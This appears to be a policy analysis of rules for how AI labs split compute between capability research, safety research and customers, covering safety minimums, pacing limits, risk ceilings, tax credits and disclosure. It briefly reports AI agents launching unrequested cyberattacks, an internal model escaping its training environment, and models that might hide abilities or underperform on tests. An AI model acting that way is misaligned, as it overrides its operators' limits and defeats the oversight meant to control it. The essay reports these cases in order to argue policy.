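A minimum share doesn't require a lab to slow down. Large could meet the one-third rule at the start of the year by buying $1.64 billion of extra compute for safety and leaving its capability research unchanged. It could also meet the rule by relabeling some of its capability research as safety research, or by giving its safety team tasks that nobody expects to matter.

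In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a stronger version that, according to Gan, would set minimum compute shares for both customers and transparent safety research. Together, the two minimums would limit the share left for everything else. To use invented percentages, if customers had to get at least 60% of a lab's compute and safety research at least 15%, capability research could use no more than 25%. A lab that now uses 50% for capability research would have to halve that share. But if its total compute doubles every six months, capability research would be back to its original amount of compute six months later.

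Requiring safety research to be transparent is useful because rivals could use the results and outsiders could spot capability research under a safety label. Gan's calculations suggest that this kind of checking is valuable. They cover a regulator who has to set the shares before knowing how safety research works. If the regulator doesn't know whether safety work also advances capabilities, the chosen shares can leave the probability of catastrophe up to 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. That figure assumes the main service budget and that customers can use all the freed research chips. Learning whether safety research is unproductive wouldn't reduce that worst case.

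### Limits on capability research and its speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that labs also had to advance capabilities more slowly. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

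He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. In his view, a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models available then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. This fits Gan's finding that delay helps only if safety researchers use the time well.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The AI Futures Project's Plan A centres on an international deal in which the United States and China would jointly regulate frontier AI, according to Planned Obsolescence's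 *total research transparency would be nice*.

Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that in September Amodei floated two ways to limit the rate of progress. One was to cap the compute used for capability research. The other was to set capability thresholds and block any model that reached one without matching safety and security.

A compute cap is relatively easy to check, but the same compute produces more progress as AI gets better at research. In Gan's scenario, research productivity rises tenfold and progress depends on the square root of compute, so a regulator would have to cut research compute by a factor of 100 to keep the pace steady. A lab could also pass off research as customer service, for example by learning from its conversations with users.

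Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer rather than only for slowing down. A government agency could stop a lab from training a model at all, which Parekh describes as close to a licence to train. Thresholds depend on good tests, though, and a lab could train a model to do badly on them, or a model might hide its abilities. A lab could also stop just below a threshold and run far more copies of the model, which would raise the state hazard without breaking the rule.

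Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a lab may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to commercial pressure. If a lab finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for 12% of the time, and a 90-day wait for 75%. Research would slow by less than these percentages, because the lab could keep using the previous model during the wait.

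Safety and security researchers at Anthropic can use the new model during the two-week wait, so they get better help than capability researchers in that time, although neither group's budget changes. A lab could weaken the rule by improving its models in steps so small that no single model counts as a significant advance.

A draft bill in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, which is as long as the whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario. The government would also need an agreed measure of growth. METR's two estimates of Anthropic's speed-up are 1.9 and 1.4 times, so whether a lab exceeded a limit of 1.5 could depend on the measure used.

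### Pauses that an annual share can miss

OpenAI slowed its training twice in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, attributed the first slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. The pause covered only some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026), and Axios reported that it would last two weeks.

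The second pause followed an escape on September 20, when an internal research model found a gap in the filters around its restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute they freed, so this example uses a hypothetical lab that devotes 6% of its research compute to safety and stops half of its capability research for 25 days.

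| What happens to the freed chips | Safety share during the pause | Safety share for the year |
|---|---|---|
| They sit idle, and the lab makes up the lost work later | 11% | 6.0% |
| They sit idle, and the lab doesn't make up the work | 11% | 6.2% |
| Safety researchers use them | 53% | 9.2% |

In the first two rows, the pause's effect on the annual share would be too small to distinguish from ordinary errors in classifying research. Yet a pause when a model has escaped could matter more for safety than anything else the lab did that year. The pause in the last row does show up in the annual share, but an outsider couldn't tell it from a small, steady increase in safety research.

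Anthropic's delay in training its next model, which freed staff for security and monitoring, could be just as hard to see. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability teams to safety and security work and more than 100 others were following. Those moves would raise a safety share based on headcount, but a share based on compute might not change if the chips freed by the delay ran other capability experiments.

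### Limits on estimated risk

The AI Futures Project also proposes a monthly ceiling on risk. A lab would estimate the hazard from its models and plans, and if the estimate exceeded the ceiling, it would have to slow down or do more to make its AI safe. This is the most direct of the three kinds of rule. Whether a lab's safety share is 3% or 30% doesn't matter under a ceiling, and a lab that is unusually good at safety may move faster than its rivals.

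But a monthly ceiling doesn't limit total risk. At 0.1% a month, the probability of catastrophe reaches 1.8% after 18 months and 6.9% after six years. If the ceiling applied to each lab separately, ten labs at the limit would together produce a hazard of 1% a month. A regulator would therefore need a ceiling for the whole industry and some way to divide it among the labs.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can measure the hazard. Gan runs the same 18-month takeoff with starting probabilities of 75%, 25% and 5%, which correspond to average hazards of 7.7%, 1.6% and 0.3% a month. To meet a ceiling of 1% a month, labs would have to cut the average hazard by 87% on the first estimate, by 37% on the second and not at all on the third. A lab could therefore avoid slowing down by choosing a sufficiently optimistic forecast.

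Outside evaluators could make their own estimates, but Mills reports doubts about their independence, given their close ties to the industry and the investors and funders they share with it. She adds that thousands of partly autonomous agents would be extremely hard to audit in real time.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank IFP, combines a risk limit with a change in how labs use their resources. IFP would first identify the kinds of automated AI research most likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, developing new applications or doing safety work. Such thresholds are easier to apply than a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe, because a regulator only has to judge whether a particular activity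 has become dangerous. But a threshold in the wrong place would leave labs free to do dangerous research or push them out of harmless research.

### Changing the ratio through taxes

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose using the tax code. They estimate that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. (Anthropic's 6% is a ratio of about 16 to 1 within research compute.) Their plan would create a tax credit for safety research, offer incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety projects. They argue that a credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so American companies wouldn't fall behind China.

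A credit lowers the price of safety work but doesn't make a lab do more of it. Suppose the government refunds 30 cents of every dollar spent on safety. If Large carried on as before, it would receive $90 million for work it was already doing, and would spend $87 million of that on other things if it kept to its usual proportions. The government could limit the credit to increases in safety spending, but Large could then relabel $160 million of its reliability work as safety work and collect $48 million.

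The credit also does not restrict capability research, which makes it politically appealing but is a weakness if capabilities spending is the main source of danger. Taking back benefits from unsafe developers would discourage dangerous research somewhat, but officials would have to decide which developers are unsafe, which is as hard as enforcing a risk ceiling. Gan notes that Jones also raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. The tax would make capability research more expensive, but it would also raise the cost of serving customers.

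### Emissions per unit of output

Climate policy offers a precedent for the difference between ratios and totals. In 2009 China pledged to cut its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. It beat the target. The government's white paper *Responding to Climate Change* (2021) reported a cut of 48.4%. But the economy grew about 3.5-fold over the same period, and

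total emissions = emissions per unit of output × output

so emissions changed by a factor of 0.516 × 3.5, or about 1.8. The Global Carbon Project's estimates show a similar rise, from about 6 billion tonnes in 2005 to about 11 billion in 2020.

The European Union instead capped total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry. By 2023 those emissions were about 47% below their 2005 level, according to the European Commission. The cap was one reason, but renewable energy also got cheaper and some industry shrank. For years the cap was too high, and companies built up a surplus of around two billion permits. A cap on capability research could fail in the same way if it were set above what labs already planned to use.

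A lab can meet a minimum safety share while the total danger grows, just as China can meet its target for emissions per unit of output while its total emissions grow. The safety share is weaker in one respect, because it measures effort, which may or may not reduce harm, while China's target measures harm itself.

The analogy with carbon emissions is poor in other ways. Unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, which has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, an hour of compute can be harmless at a lab far behind the frontier and dangerous at a leading one. The effect of that hour also changes as research methods improve. Nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of capability research adds, whereas scientists know roughly how much warming a given total of emissions causes. Safety knowledge also has no close equivalent among emissions targets, because one published discovery could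 make every later model safer. That is a reason to keep a minimum for safety research even with a cap on capabilities.

### Who would limits protect?

Any limit on capability research could favour the labs that are already ahead. If a regulator froze each lab's capability research at its present amount, Large would keep its lead of almost 28 to 1 over Small indefinitely. An equal cap for every lab, say $1 billion a year, would let Small catch up, but it would also bring more labs to the frontier, and in most of the racing models more competitors make a race riskier. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh, which would spare small labs the cost of compliance until they get close.

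Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to the people who would set the limits, though not to limits themselves. He agrees that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly, and he thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself.

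Others think labs shouldn't slow down at all. Mills reports that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and promised not to stifle it. The chief architect of the software company Palantir told her that people can work out how to scale AI safely, partly by using open models. Chip makers have a more direct interest. As Parekh points out, a compute cap would reduce demand for chips, while capability thresholds wouldn't do so directly.

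Supporters of limits disagree about how far to go. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that U.S. states should be free to go further than federal law and that labs should stay liable for the harm they cause. But he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, so he doubts that getting other labs to match them justifies how much Anthropic speeds up the race. On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that the proposal includes no waiting period, enforcement or role for government.

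The charge that a rule protects incumbents is strongest when the leading labs write the rule and check their own compliance. It is weaker against a cap that burdens the leaders most, such as the equal cap of $1 billion.

### What a lab would have to publish

To judge a lab's spending, an outsider would need a few figures for the same period, preferably reported monthly so that pauses are visible.

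| Figure | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Compute used for capability research | How large the effort to build stronger models is, and how fast it is growing |
| Compute used for safety research, with mixed work listed separately | The safety amount, and a safety share under either a strict or a generous definition |
| Compute used for customers, and compute left idle | Where chips go when a lab cuts its research |
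| Speed of capability progress, with the dates of any pauses | Whether the lab is really slowing down or getting more from each chip |
| Estimated hazard, from the lab and from an outside evaluator | Whether safety work is keeping up with the danger |

Suppose Large announces that its safety share of research compute has risen from 6% to 12%. The first two figures show whether it doubled its safety research or halved its capability research. If it halved its capability research, the third shows whether it used the chips to serve customers instead. The fourth would show if a lab had halved its research compute but kept advancing as quickly because its AI had become better at research.

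Gan proposes a similar list and would also measure how much particular pieces of safety work lower the assessed hazard. This would distinguish a more competent lab from a less competent one with the same budget, which the compute figures can't do. It would also be the hardest figure to produce, because it depends on the same uncertain estimates as a risk ceiling.

Labs don't yet keep all of these accounts. Anthropic's share filing describes its compute planning as "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and Gan points out that the company's 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. Some of the figures should be easy to check from outside, because cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. An evaluator would have to look at the research itself to tell whether an experiment is meant to make the model safer or more capable, because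 cloud providers can't see that.
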